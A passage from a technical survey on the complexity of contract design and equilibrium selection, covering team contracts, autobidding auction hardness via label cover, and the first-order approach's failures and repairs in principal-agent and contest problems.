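Much of the other work on team contracts uses a simpler model where each agent has a single action and either works or shirks. Two agents can then form only four teams, so a problem can be hard only with many agents. The single-action model is a special case of the model with many actions, so hardness results for the simple model also hold for the richer one, and algorithms for the richer model work for the simple one.

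Listing the chance of success f(S) for every team S would take 2ⁿ entries, so algorithms usually obtain f through queries. A *value query* returns f(S) for one team. A *demand query* takes a price for each worker and returns the team with the highest f(S) minus the sum of its workers' prices. In the table, a factor of 3 means the algorithm guarantees at least a third of the best revenue.

| Type of project | Meaning | Example | One action per agent | Many actions per agent |
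|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | each worker adds a fixed amount | salespeople with separate territories | FPTAS | FPTAS |
| Weighted matroid rank | only the most valuable compatible members count | cables, where one that closes a loop adds nothing | EPTAS, no FPTAS | constant factor, no PTAS |
| OXS | value of the best assignment of workers to jobs | translators who each take one document | APX-complete: constant factor, no PTAS | constant factor, no PTAS |
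| Submodular | a worker adds less the more others work | inspectors who may find the same faults | factor 3.287 with both kinds of query, 6.128 with value queries only | constant factor, no PTAS |
| Subadditive | two groups together achieve no more than the sum of what each achieves alone | a project where a second worker adds nothing but a third does | factor of order √n, and no better | factor of order √n, and no better |
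| Ultra | teams can trade members without losing value (defined below) | a vote that needs a fixed number of supporters | no factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in n | the same |
| Supermodular | a worker adds more the more others work | a machine that needs all its parts | hard for large teams | no finite factor, even with two agents |

The step from an FPTAS to an EPTAS depends on hitting an exact total. Suppose each worker's cost is the square of what he adds. A worker who adds v then needs a share of v²/v = v. A team that adds V in total earns the firm (1 − V)V, which is highest at V = 1/2. If three workers add 3/16, 5/16 and 6/16, the first two together add exactly 1/2 and the firm earns 0.25. If they add 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, no team adds exactly 1/2 and the best one earns the firm 0.245. Finding the exact optimum therefore means solving subset sum, but missing 1/2 in the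 second example lowers the firm's earnings by only 2%.

An FPTAS is fast enough to detect such small gaps when the numbers in the input are small. For additive projects this causes no contradiction, because subset sum with small numbers is easy. Under general compatibility rules, the firm has to find a full compatible team with an exact total weight, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do that even when the weights are small. Feldman and colleagues use this to rule out an FPTAS.

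The EPTAS works because the firm never needs a redundant worker. In a team without redundant members, each worker adds his own weight whoever else is on the team, so his share is known in advance. The algorithm tries a series of pay budgets and looks for the most valuable compatible team within each.

With OXS projects, a worker's share depends on who could replace him. Suppose a specialist produces 3 in his job, and a colleague who now produces 1 elsewhere could produce 2 in that job. If the specialist left and the colleague took over, output would fall by only 2, so the firm has to offer the specialist a share 50% larger than if no one could replace him. The firm does best with a team in which few members could replace others. Feldman and colleagues construct projects where finding this team amounts to splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the split, which is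 APX-complete.

For subadditive projects, Ezra and colleagues use a simple algorithm that, with 100 agents, forms ten groups of ten and tries offering each group in turn a share of 2.5% per agent. It also tries each agent alone and keeps the best contract it finds. If no single agent is worth much alone, the agents' total costs must be small, so a 2.5% share is enough to motivate at least one group that produces about a tenth of the value. The algorithm is proven to achieve at least 1/(8000√n) of the optimum with n agents, which is 1/80,000 for 100 agents, so the result mainly shows how the loss grows with n. All agents who get a share get the same one, so the result also bounds what a firm can lose by insisting on equal pay.

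A project is *ultra* if, for any two teams X and Y with Y at least as large, any worker who is only in X can trade places with some worker who is only in Y without lowering the sum of the two teams' values. With one agent, ultra projects are as tractable as gross substitutes, but Feldman and colleagues show that this changes with many agents. In their construction, success depends only on how many people work, except that one hidden team of half the workers does slightly worse than other teams of its size. Only that team plus one extra worker is profitable. With 40 workers there are about 138 billion teams of 20, and each value query rules out at most one. But the best revenue is about 0.0008 of the project's value, so a principal who gives up loses very little in absolute terms.

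### The square-root prices behind the constant factors

The constant factors for submodular projects come from pricing workers in a way that limits the total pay. The algorithm starts by guessing a number x.

1. Give worker i, whose cost is cᵢ, the price pᵢ = √(cᵢx).
2. Ask for the team D with the highest f(D) minus prices. Each member adds at least his price, since otherwise the team would score higher without him.
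3. Remove members one at a time until the chance of success is as close as possible to x/2. Call the remaining team U. With fewer colleagues, each remaining worker adds at least as much as before.
4. Offer each remaining worker the share he needs, cᵢ/fᵢ(U), where fᵢ(U) is what he adds to U.

Because fᵢ(U) is at least pᵢ, this share is at most cᵢ/pᵢ, which equals pᵢ/x and so is at most fᵢ(U)/x. In a submodular project, the members' contributions fᵢ(U) sum to at most f(U), so the shares sum to at most f(U)/x, or about a half. The firm therefore keeps at least half of x/2, or about x/4.

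The guess x can be large because the best team S* is one of the teams the demand query compares. If the firm pays out a total share t for S*, the prices of the members of S* add up to at most √(t f(S*) x). D therefore succeeds with probability at least f(S*) − √(t f(S*) x), which is enough for step 3 as long as x is no more than about half of f(S*).

Suppose 100 workers each add 0.01 at a cost of 0.00005, so each needs a share of 0.5%. The firm earns the most, 0.5, by hiring all of them. With x = 1, the price is about 0.007, so the demand query returns all 100 workers. The algorithm removes half of them and earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, more than the guaranteed 0.25. It also tries other values of x, and x = 1.9 leaves 95 workers and earns 0.499.

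A single worker with a very large contribution could spoil step 3, because removing him might lower the chance of success far below x/2. At most one member of the best team can take more than about 84% of its total pay, so the algorithm also considers each worker alone and keeps the better result. The original method set this threshold at one half and used only the best team's reward. Feldman and colleagues also use its total pay, which improves the factor from 258 to 3.287 with both kinds of query and raises the guarantee from 0.4% to 30% of the optimum. With value queries only, the factor falls from 642.7 to 6.128, and the guarantee rises from 0.16% to 16%.

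### What the principal could gain from random or correlated behaviour

These guarantees compare the algorithm's revenue with that of the best pure equilibrium. Agents who learn by repeated play may instead reach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint actions under which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed set of actions. In their work on robustness, Dütting and colleagues (2025) compare the best revenue from coarse correlated equilibria with the best from pure equilibria, allowing a different contract for each.

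For submodular and XOS projects, the gap is at most a constant factor. The proof starts from correlated behaviour in which each agent prefers following along to doing nothing. It scales up the agents' shares and picks the actions that maximise the game's potential, which form a pure equilibrium with a comparable chance of success. This works if the original shares leave the principal enough of the value to pay more. If they do not, a contract with one important agent is enough. So an algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee against pure equilibria also has one against correlated behaviour, with a worse constant.

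For subadditive projects, the gap can grow like √n. Dütting and colleagues gave an upper bound of order n, which Ezra and colleagues lowered to order √n. Supermodular projects with one action per agent have no gap. When each agent has many actions, correlated equilibria still bring no gain, but coarse correlated equilibria can increase the principal's earnings by an arbitrarily large factor. For projects that are neither subadditive nor supermodular, the gap can be arbitrarily large with four agents who either work or shirk.

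In the earlier example with complementary workers, private recommendations raised revenue from 0.48 to 0.56. The firm in that example made each worker's pay depend on what it had recommended, whereas the comparisons here keep each agent's share fixed.

### Automated bidders in ad auctions

Equilibrium selection can be hard even when the principal has no rules left to choose. Many advertisers now give an automated bidder a *return-on-spend* target, such as two dollars of value for every dollar spent, instead of bidding for each advertising slot themselves. The bidder tries to win as much value as possible while meeting the target, which means that it may not pay more in total than the suitably rescaled value of its slots to the advertiser.

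In the standard model, each bidder multiplies all its values by a single number between 1 and a cap M, and bids the result. The highest bidder wins each slot and pays the second-highest bid. In an *autobidding equilibrium*, every bidder stays within its limit, and any bidder below its limit has a multiplier of M. Tied bidders may split a slot in any proportions that produce an equilibrium, because an equilibrium may not exist under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

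Suppose M = 10 and there are three bidders and four slots. The values for slots 1 to 3 are in millionths of a dollar and those for slot 4 are in dollars, so only slot 4 matters for revenue.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |

Bidders 1 and 2 cannot both use the multiplier 10, because slot 3 would then cost 10,000 and is worth only 1,000, but either can use it while the other uses 1. If bidder 1 uses 10, it pays 1,001 for slots 1 and 3, which are worth 1,010 to it, and bidder 2 pays its full value of 10 for slot 2. Bidder 1 also bids 10 × 0.10 = 1 for slot 4, so bidder 3 has to pay $1 for it. If bidder 2 uses 10, bidder 1 bids only 0.10 for slot 4, and bidder 3 pays 10 cents. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same auction, and the platform earns ten times as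 much from slot 4 in one as in the other.

The choice of equilibrium also affects *welfare*, the total value of the slots to those who win them. Add a fifth slot that is worth $1 to a new bidder 4 and about $0.10 to bidder 3. If bidder 3 pays $1 for slot 4, it has almost nothing left and gets about 1% of the fifth slot, so welfare is about $2. If it pays $0.10, it has enough left to outbid bidder 4 for the fifth slot, and welfare is about $1.11. As the cap rises, the ratio between the two welfare figures approaches 2.

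### How an auction encodes a labelling puzzle

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, build large auctions from pieces like these. They reduce from *label cover*, a puzzle on a network in which every node gets one label and each link accepts only certain pairs of labels. The aim is to satisfy as many links as possible. For any small δ, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling satisfies every link from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ of them.

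1. For each node, create one bidder per label, with values like those of bidders 1 and 2. At most one of them can have a high multiplier, and that bidder's label becomes the node's label.
2. For each link and each pair of labels that it accepts, add a bidder whose multiplier is high exactly when both labels are in use. A few auxiliary bidders and slots produce this behaviour.
3. For each link, add a bidder like bidder 3. It pays about 1 for its slot if the link is satisfied and about 1/M otherwise.
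4. Scale down the values in the first two steps so that they hardly affect revenue or welfare.

Revenue in equilibrium is then roughly the number of satisfied links. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1/δ of the best revenue would solve the puzzle. By letting δ shrink as the network grows, Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to approximate the best revenue to within a factor of some power of the logarithm of the auction's size.

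The welfare proof adds a slot like the fifth one above for each link. Welfare is then roughly the number of links plus the number of satisfied links, so it differs by almost a factor of 2 between the two kinds of network. Finding an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 2 − ε of the best equilibrium's is therefore NP-hard for any constant ε > 0. Every autobidding equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium with a better constant-factor guarantee than every equilibrium already has.

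Finding an equilibrium can be hard in general, but it is trivial in the auctions that Anagnostides and colleagues construct. Only finding a good one is hard, as in the cable networks. A platform that wanted to steer its bidders towards the best equilibrium would first have to solve this problem.

The platform can limit the revenue it loses to a bad equilibrium if it can estimate the advertisers' values and use the estimates as reserve prices. Suppose each estimate is at most the true value and at least a fraction γ of it. For γ = 0.8, it is still NP-hard to guarantee more than 80% of the best equilibrium revenue, but earlier work had shown that every equilibrium earns at least about that much. Better estimates therefore narrow the revenue gap between the worst and best equilibria.

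Some of the hardness remains even if the bidders never settle into an equilibrium. If they only have to meet their return targets on average over time, the best revenue is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of about 1.58. If they also raise their multipliers after a long period with money to spare, the best welfare is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of about 1.23.

### What each result assumes

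Some of these results depend on an unproved assumption, and others simply count queries.

| Result | Rests on |
|---|---|
| Supermodular, two agents: no finite factor | P ≠ NP |
| Weighted matroid rank, two agents with many actions: no PTAS | P ≠ NP |
| OXS, one action per agent: no PTAS | P ≠ NP |
| Autobidding: no factor 2 − ε for welfare, no small power of a logarithm for revenue | P ≠ NP |
| Autobidding: no small power of the auction's size for revenue | P ≠ NP and the projection games conjecture |
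| Weighted matroid rank, one action per agent: no FPTAS | number of queries |
| Gross substitutes, two agents: search is hard | number of queries |
| Subadditive: no factor better than order √n | number of queries |
| Ultra: no factor below exponential | number of queries |

Under the *projection games conjecture*, label cover stays hard for very small δ even with a modest number of labels. The query bounds hold whether or not P = NP, but they apply only to algorithms that learn about the project through queries. A principal who has a formula for f may be able to work out from it what queries would take too long to reveal, such as the hidden team in an ultra project.

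None of these results uses the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Some well-known lower bounds for ordinary games do. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015) studied the problem of finding an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible, in games where two players have N actions each and may randomise. A known algorithm takes about N^(log N) steps, and they proved that no algorithm can be substantially faster if the hypothesis holds.

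In October 2026, an AI system built by OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). The lower bound of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein therefore lost its support, but this does not imply that a faster algorithm exists. Their reduction, which turns a formula with n variables into a game with roughly 2^√n actions, is still valid, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game problem would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps. Whether the game problem is hard now depends partly on whether 3-SAT can be solved that fast.

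Hazan and Krauthgamer had earlier based a lower bound for the same game problem on *planted clique*, the task of finding a group of mutually linked nodes hidden in a random network. They showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for the best approximate equilibrium would find such groups efficiently. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not undermine this lower bound, because it does not provide a polynomial-time algorithm for planted clique. Progress on planted clique could still weaken the bound.

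## What breaks when an agent's payoff is not concave

Hardness results describe worst-case inputs. On ordinary problems, a principal usually starts with the first-order approach, because it replaces the inner game with equations that set the slope of each agent's payoff to zero, and a standard solver can handle these alongside the principal's other constraints. The pricing problem with two buyers used this approach. The replacement is exact when payoffs are concave, but otherwise the solver may return behaviour that an agent would gain by changing.

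### Why a zero slope is enough for a concave payoff

A concave function never rises above any of its tangents. If the payoff has zero slope at some action, the tangent there is flat, so no other action gives a higher payoff. When actions are limited to the range from a to b, the slope must be zero at an action strictly between the limits, zero or negative at a, and zero or positive at b, as Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) state in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*.

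Contests show how much work the slope condition can save. Several contestants spend effort to win a prize worth 1, and contestant i turns each unit of effort into aᵢ units of input. Each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total input Y. The slope condition makes contestant i's share 1 − Y/aᵢ, or zero if that is negative. The shares must add up to 1, so for three contestants with aᵢ equal to 1, 1 and 0.8, we get 3 − 3.25Y = 1. Y is then about 0.62, and the shares are about 38%, 38% and 23%. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) uses this method to reduce any number of equilibrium conditions to one equation in one unknown, and proves that the equilibrium is unique as long as no contestant has increasing returns to effort. With increasing returns, there may be several equilibria or none.

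Every equilibrium satisfies the slope conditions, whatever the shape of the payoffs, provided the conditions cover actions at the limits of an agent's range. The zero-slope problem therefore allows everything the true problem allows, and possibly more. Its optimum is an upper bound on the principal's revenue, and if its solution is an equilibrium, that solution is also optimal in the true problem.

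### Mirrlees's example

The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s how badly the approach can fail. In his example, the principal picks x and wants to minimise (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², while the agent picks y to maximise

**x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²).**

The agent's payoff has two peaks, one near y = −1 with height about x and one near y = 1 with height about 1. The principal would like x = 2 and y = 1, but at x = 2 the peak near y = −1 is about twice as high as the other, so the agent chooses y near −1.

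Setting the slope of the agent's payoff to zero gives

**x = e^(4y) × (1 − y)/(1 + y).**

Minimising the principal's loss along this curve gives a point at the top of the lower hill, close to what the principal wants. The agent's payoff there is 1.04, but he can get 2.01 by moving to the higher hill.

| | x | y | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-slope solution | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| What the agent does at that x | 1.99 | −0.98 | 3.92 |
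| True optimum | 1 | 0.96 | 1.002 |

At x = 1 the agent's payoff has two equally high peaks, and he stays at the right-hand one if he breaks the tie in the principal's favour. Otherwise, the principal's loss is 4.83. Setting x = 0.99 avoids this risk, with a loss of 1.02.

Finding every candidate solution of the zero-slope problem and discarding those that are not best responses also fails here. Along the curve, the principal's loss levels off at five points, and the agent is at a best response in only one of them, near x = 1.98 and y = −0.98, where the loss is 3.92. The true optimum is not among the five. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* that the loss keeps falling along the curve as x rises past 1, so the zero-slope problem does not identify where the agent's best response jumps to another hill.

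Bai and colleagues repair the example by adding the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Within that region the zero-slope points are exactly the agent's best responses, and the solver stops at the correct answer. Their general result applies to an optimum where the agent has several best responses. It requires a direction in which the principal can move to make the desired response strictly better than its rivals. Lowering x from 1 does this, because it reduces the agent's payoff by about 1.00 per unit on the wrong hill and only 0.02 on the right one. Under some further conditions, the slope equation is then exact on that side of the optimum. This helps to describe an optimum, but using it to find one requires knowing roughly where the agent switches between responses.

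### A contest that loses a contestant

With several agents, a wrong zero-slope solution can also get the number of participants wrong. Suppose three equal contestants compete for a prize of 1, and contestant i wins with probability

**xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ),**

where xᵢ is his effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest. The exponent r, the *elasticity*, measures how strongly the result depends on effort. The designer sets r and wants as much total effort as possible.

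If a contestant's chance of winning is p, his slope condition is x = r·p(1 − p). With three equal contestants, p is 1/3, so each spends 2r/9 and gets a payoff of 1/3 − 2r/9. Once r exceeds 1.5, this payoff is negative, and a contestant would do better to spend nothing and get zero. A designer who used only the slope condition would miss this and raise r as far as possible, because total effort under that condition is 2r/3.

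At r = 1.6, the zero-slope solution has each contestant spending 0.356 for a payoff of −0.022. This is a local peak. If a contestant cuts his effort a little, his payoff falls, reaching about −0.039 at an effort of 0.12, and it returns to zero only when he quits. In the true equilibrium, two contestants spend 0.4 each and the third stays out because any effort would lose him money.

| Elasticity r | Total effort, zero-slope solution | Payoff of each contestant in it | Total effort in equilibrium |
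|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.93 or 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 or 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 1.07 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 1.40 | −0.13 | no pure equilibrium |

When r rises above 1.5, one contestant drops out and total effort falls from 1 to 0.75. Between about 1.35 and 1.5, the contest has equilibria with three active contestants and equilibria with two, so a designer who chooses r = 1.5 gets a total effort of 1 only if all three contestants expect each other to take part. At r = 2, every pure equilibrium has two active contestants and a total effort of 1, but both earn nothing and would do equally well by quitting. At r = 1.9, each earns 0.025 and total effort is still 0.95.

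### Finding the contest's equilibrium at all

*A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games* (Perez-Castrillo and Verdier, 1992) works out all the pure equilibria for contests of this kind with identical contestants. When contestants' elasticities differ, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be hard. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty comes from contestants with elasticities above 1 and up to 2.

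A contestant with an elasticity of 1 or less has a concave payoff, and his share follows from the total, as in Cornes and Hartley's method. A contestant with an elasticity r above 1 takes part only if his chance of winning is at least (r − 1)/r, since otherwise the effort costs more than it brings in. If r is above 2, he needs more than half of the total chance, so at most one such contestant can be active. Contestants with r above 1 and up to 2 need a half or less, and many combinations of them may be plausible. Forty such contestants can form about a trillion combinations, and for each one we have to check that everyone in it wants to stay and everyone outside wants to stay out.

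When the number of these contestants grows no faster than the logarithm of the total, for instance ten among a thousand, the algorithms of He et al. decide in polynomial time whether a pure equilibrium exists and compute one if it does. With more of these contestants, deciding existence is NP-complete, but an FPTAS can still find an ε-equilibrium if a pure equilibrium exists and the elasticities are bounded away from 1. A designer who has to evaluate many contest rules should therefore count these contestants before choosing a method.

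### Settling for a local equilibrium

An action profile that satisfies all the slope conditions, including those at the limits, is a *local* or *first-order Nash equilibrium*. At such a profile, no agent can move in a feasible direction that raises his payoff at a positive initial rate. Every game with smooth payoffs and closed, bounded, convex action sets has a local equilibrium, but it may not have a pure Nash equilibrium. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard. Researchers who study games between neural networks, where payoffs are rarely concave, therefore often aim for local equilibria.

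A local equilibrium may be a poor guide to what agents want. In the contest with r = 1.2, two contestants spending 0.3 each and the third spending nothing is a local equilibrium, because a very small effort hardly affects the third's chance of winning. But he could gain about 0.037 by spending 0.24.

At a local equilibrium, an agent can even be playing his worst action. Suppose agent 1 picks a and agent 2 picks b, both between 0 and 1. Agent 1 receives (a − b)² and agent 2 loses the same amount, so agent 1 wants to get away and agent 2 wants to catch up. The local equilibria are all the points with a = b, where both slopes are zero and agent 1 earns the least he can. Requiring every agent to be at a local peak would rule out these points, but then this game has no solution. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lists other stricter versions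 of local equilibrium that may not exist, and checking whether they do is NP-hard.

Ordinary local equilibria always exist but can be hard to find. The relevant complexity class is *PPAD*, whose standard problem is to find another end of a path in an enormous network when given one end. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when there are only two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each of their many variables can be set independently to any value between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs needed constraints that tied the two agents' choices together. Soleymani and colleagues report that the problem stays hard when the payoffs are quadratic, meaning that each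 term multiplies at most two variables, and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also proves hardness for functions of this kind.

For a single agent, finding a point with nearly zero slope is easy because every uphill step raises his payoff. Since the payoff is bounded, the slope must become small after a limited number of steps. With two opposed agents, each step by one can undo the other's gain, and the pair may cycle without settling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof implies that no general score can rule this out unless PPAD-hard problems are much easier than most researchers believe.

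Some methods do eventually reach a local equilibrium. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* extends one such method from two opposed players to several players with unrelated payoffs. Given the hardness results, we should not expect such a method to finish in polynomial time on every game.

Soleymani and colleagues describe an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. In their game, two opposed agents each choose three numbers, the payoffs are quadratic, and the local equilibria form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule that leaves every local equilibrium fixed can make the whole set of local equilibria stable and draw every starting point to it. Such a rule would have to map a solid box onto a loop while keeping every point of the loop in place, and no continuous map can do this. The result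 covers the usual gradient and momentum methods with their standard convergence proofs, but not randomised methods or those that aim for one particular local equilibrium. It matters less than PPAD-hardness to a principal who needs only one prediction.

Cai and colleagues make the problem tractable by looking for a weaker solution, a distribution over joint actions under which no agent gains much, on average, by shifting all his actions a small distance δ in a fixed direction. If every agent repeatedly takes gradient steps, the record of their play becomes such a distribution. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², no agent can gain more than ε + δ²L/2, where L bounds how fast the payoffs' slopes change. With L = 2 and shifts of up to 0.1, the second term is 0.01. For a related concept defined through slopes, *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running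 time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Cai and colleagues also show that the δ² is close to the best possible. If every deviation of size up to δ is allowed, a guarantee that shrinks noticeably faster than δ² is NP-hard to achieve, even with one agent.

These guarantees cover only small moves, so they could hold even if the supplier from the first section were at his lower peak. Whether a principal should trust a local equilibrium therefore depends on the agents. It may predict the behaviour of algorithms that adjust in small steps better than a Nash equilibrium does, but it may be badly wrong about firms that compare business plans.

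### When the first-order approach is valid

The approach works when the zero-slope point the principal relies on is the global maximum of each agent's payoff. Concavity guarantees this but is not necessary. The contestants' payoffs are not concave for any r above 1, yet the zero-slope solution is an equilibrium up to r = 1.5.

A salesperson with a target can face a close choice between two effort levels. Her sales are normally distributed around her effort a with a standard deviation of 1, effort costs her a²/10, and she gets a bonus if sales exceed 3. Effort raises her chance of a bonus slowly at first, fastest around the target, and slowly again beyond it, so her payoff can have one peak at high effort and another at almost no effort.

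| Bonus | Effort if she tries | Payoff if she tries | Payoff if she gives up | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3.27 | −0.04 | 0.00 | gives up |
| 2.0 | 3.51 | 0.16 | 0.00 | tries |

The slope at the higher effort is zero in both rows. With the larger bonus, the first-order approach gives the right answer even though the payoff still has two peaks.

Economists have studied this question mostly for one agent with hidden effort, whose wage depends on a random output. Before Mirrlees, they assumed that the approach was valid. William Rogerson in 1985 and Ian Jewitt in 1988 gave conditions under which it is. Rogerson's conditions require, among other things, that effort has diminishing returns in reducing the chance that output falls below any given level. This excludes normally distributed output, as in the bonus example. Jewitt's conditions cover more cases, but his proof fails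 if wages have a lower limit, because the limit puts a kink in the contract and the agent's payoff may no longer be concave.

Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, argue that these conditions are so restrictive because they have to work for every *reservation utility*, the utility the agent could get elsewhere. They allow a lower limit on wages and prove that the approach is valid once the reservation utility is high enough, under two main conditions:

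- The agent is at least moderately risk-averse.
- For a large enough range of poor outputs, more effort makes each output less likely at a diminishing rate.

The second condition can hold for the normal, Poisson, exponential and binomial distributions, among others.

In their main example, effort is worth on the order of $100,000 to the principal and output has a standard deviation of $50,000. When the agent's reservation wage is −$1,000, the best contract pays only for quite high output, and the agent is tempted to give up, like the salesperson. When the reservation wage is higher, the contract starts paying at lower outputs. This raises the agent's payoff from working by more than it raises the payoff from giving up, and the approach was valid at every positive reservation wage they plotted.

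The theorem does not specify in general how high the reservation utility has to be, so Azevedo and Wolff also tested 25 specifications numerically. In all those without a Student-t distribution, the approach held at every reservation wage above a threshold, which was at most slightly higher than what the principal would pay an agent with no alternative. The approach often failed for the Student-t distribution, under which extreme outputs are weak evidence about effort. Azevedo and Wolff also give counterexamples with risk-neutral agents. The theorem takes the effort the principal asks for as given, but the numerical results were similar when the principal could choose it.

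This is good evidence that the approach suits ordinary employment contracts with one worker whose effort is a single number. The evidence does not carry over to several agents, because each agent's temptation to give up then depends on the others. In the contest, the zero-slope solution for n equal contestants is an equilibrium only up to an elasticity of n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three contestants, 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. As contestants are added, the limit falls towards 1, the elasticity at which payoffs stop being concave.

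## Reformulations that keep the full best-response condition

The zero-slope condition fails because it compares an agent's action only with nearby actions. To exclude false solutions, the principal must also account for distant deviations, by computing the best deviation, listing deviations on a grid, proving algebraically that no deviation benefits the agent, or searching for the one deviation that matters most.

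### Comparing with the best deviation

The equilibrium constraint in the first section compared each agent's payoff with the highest he could reach, given what the others do. Write Vᵢ(m, x₋ᵢ) for that highest payoff, which is agent i's *value function*. The constraint is then

**uᵢ(m, x) ≥ Vᵢ(m, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i.**

This reformulation is exact for any number of agents and any shape of payoff, but each evaluation of Vᵢ requires a global search over agent i's actions. Vᵢ also tends to have kinks where the best response switches. In Mirrlees's example, where the principal picks x and the agent picks y, the slope of the value function jumps from 0.02 to 1.00 at the optimum, x = 1.

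Standard solvers also work poorly with this constraint. They compute a *multiplier* for each constraint, the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint loosens. The usual regularity conditions, which guarantee a finite multiplier, require that some small move from the solution makes the inequality strict. No such move exists here, because an agent can never earn more than his maximum. Bai and colleagues trace this observation to a 1995 paper by Ye and Zhu and note that even a weaker regularity condition fails.

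For example, suppose the agent chooses y to maximise −(y − x)², where x is the principal's choice, and the principal earns y − x². The agent copies x, so the principal does best at x = 0.5 and earns 0.25. If the agent accepted a loss of ε, the principal could have y = x + √ε and would gain √ε. The gain would be 100 times the tolerance at ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 times the tolerance at ε = 0.000001. The ratio of gain to tolerance is 1/√ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

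One way round this is to move the constraint into the objective as a penalty:

**maximise R(m, x) − λ × the sum over i of [Vᵢ(m, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(m, x)].**

Each bracket is the amount agent i could gain by deviating. In the copying example, the penalised optimum has these properties:

| Weight λ | Revenue reported | Agent's possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.000025 |
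| 1,000 | 0.2505 | 0.00000025 |

At λ = 10, the agent has almost nothing to gain by deviating, yet the reported revenue is 20% too high. In general, suppose revenue cannot exceed R̄ and the principal knows an equilibrium that earns R₀. At the penalised optimum, the agents' total gain from deviating is then at most (R̄ − R₀)/λ, because the known equilibrium scores R₀ with no penalty. This bound holds for any number of agents, but only if the solver finds the global optimum of the penalised problem.

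Adding the slope condition, here y = x, gives the exact answer at any λ. The slope condition excludes nearby deviations, so the value function only has to exclude distant ones. Ye and Zhu proposed this combination in 2010. According to Bai and colleagues, later work showed that a finite penalty is then enough in typical problems where the principal chooses a single number.

### Adding deviations as they turn up

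The *cutting-plane* version avoids the value function by keeping a short list of deviations for each agent:

1. Solve the principal's problem with the slope conditions and one constraint, uᵢ(m, x) ≥ uᵢ(m, d, x₋ᵢ), for each listed deviation d.
2. Search for each agent's best deviation from the solution.
3. If some agent gains more than a tolerance ε, add that deviation to his list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

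In Mirrlees's example, the list starts empty, and step 1 returns the false optimum at x = 1.99 and y = 0.89. Adding the single deviation y = −1 requires

**x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²) ≥ x + exp(−4),**

which excludes the false optimum and, along the right-hand hill, every x above about 1.0016.

| Deviations listed | x | y | Principal's loss | Agent's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.97 |
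| −1 | 1.0016 | 0.96 | 0.9986 | 0.0015 |
| −1 and −0.958 | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 1.0018 | below 0.00000001 |

The second deviation is the agent's best response to x = 1.0016, and adding it gives the true optimum to eight digits. Each round also gives a lower bound on the principal's loss, because it imposes only some of the true constraints.

With several agents, listing one deviation for each can be enough to prove a mechanism optimal. In the contest for a prize of 1, using only the zero-slope condition led to raising the elasticity r as far as possible. If we list only the deviation "spend nothing", each contestant's payoff must be at least zero. The payoffs add up to 1 minus total effort, so total effort cannot exceed 1. The equilibrium with three active contestants at r = 1.5 reaches this bound and is therefore optimal.

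Mirrlees repaired the first-order approach in a similar way. Ke and Ryan (2018) explain in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* that he added a "no-jump" constraint for every other action at which the agent's payoff has zero slope. This was hard to apply because the principal had to know all these actions in advance, for every possible contract. The cutting-plane method finds them during the search.

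Azevedo and Wolff use such a method for one worker with hidden effort. For a given effort level, the cheapest contract has a formula with one unknown number per constraint, so the computer searches over only a few numbers. In their benchmarks, a run took 3 to 14 milliseconds, partly because the slope condition alone was often enough. But the search can stop at a local optimum, and the step that adds deviations can also get stuck.

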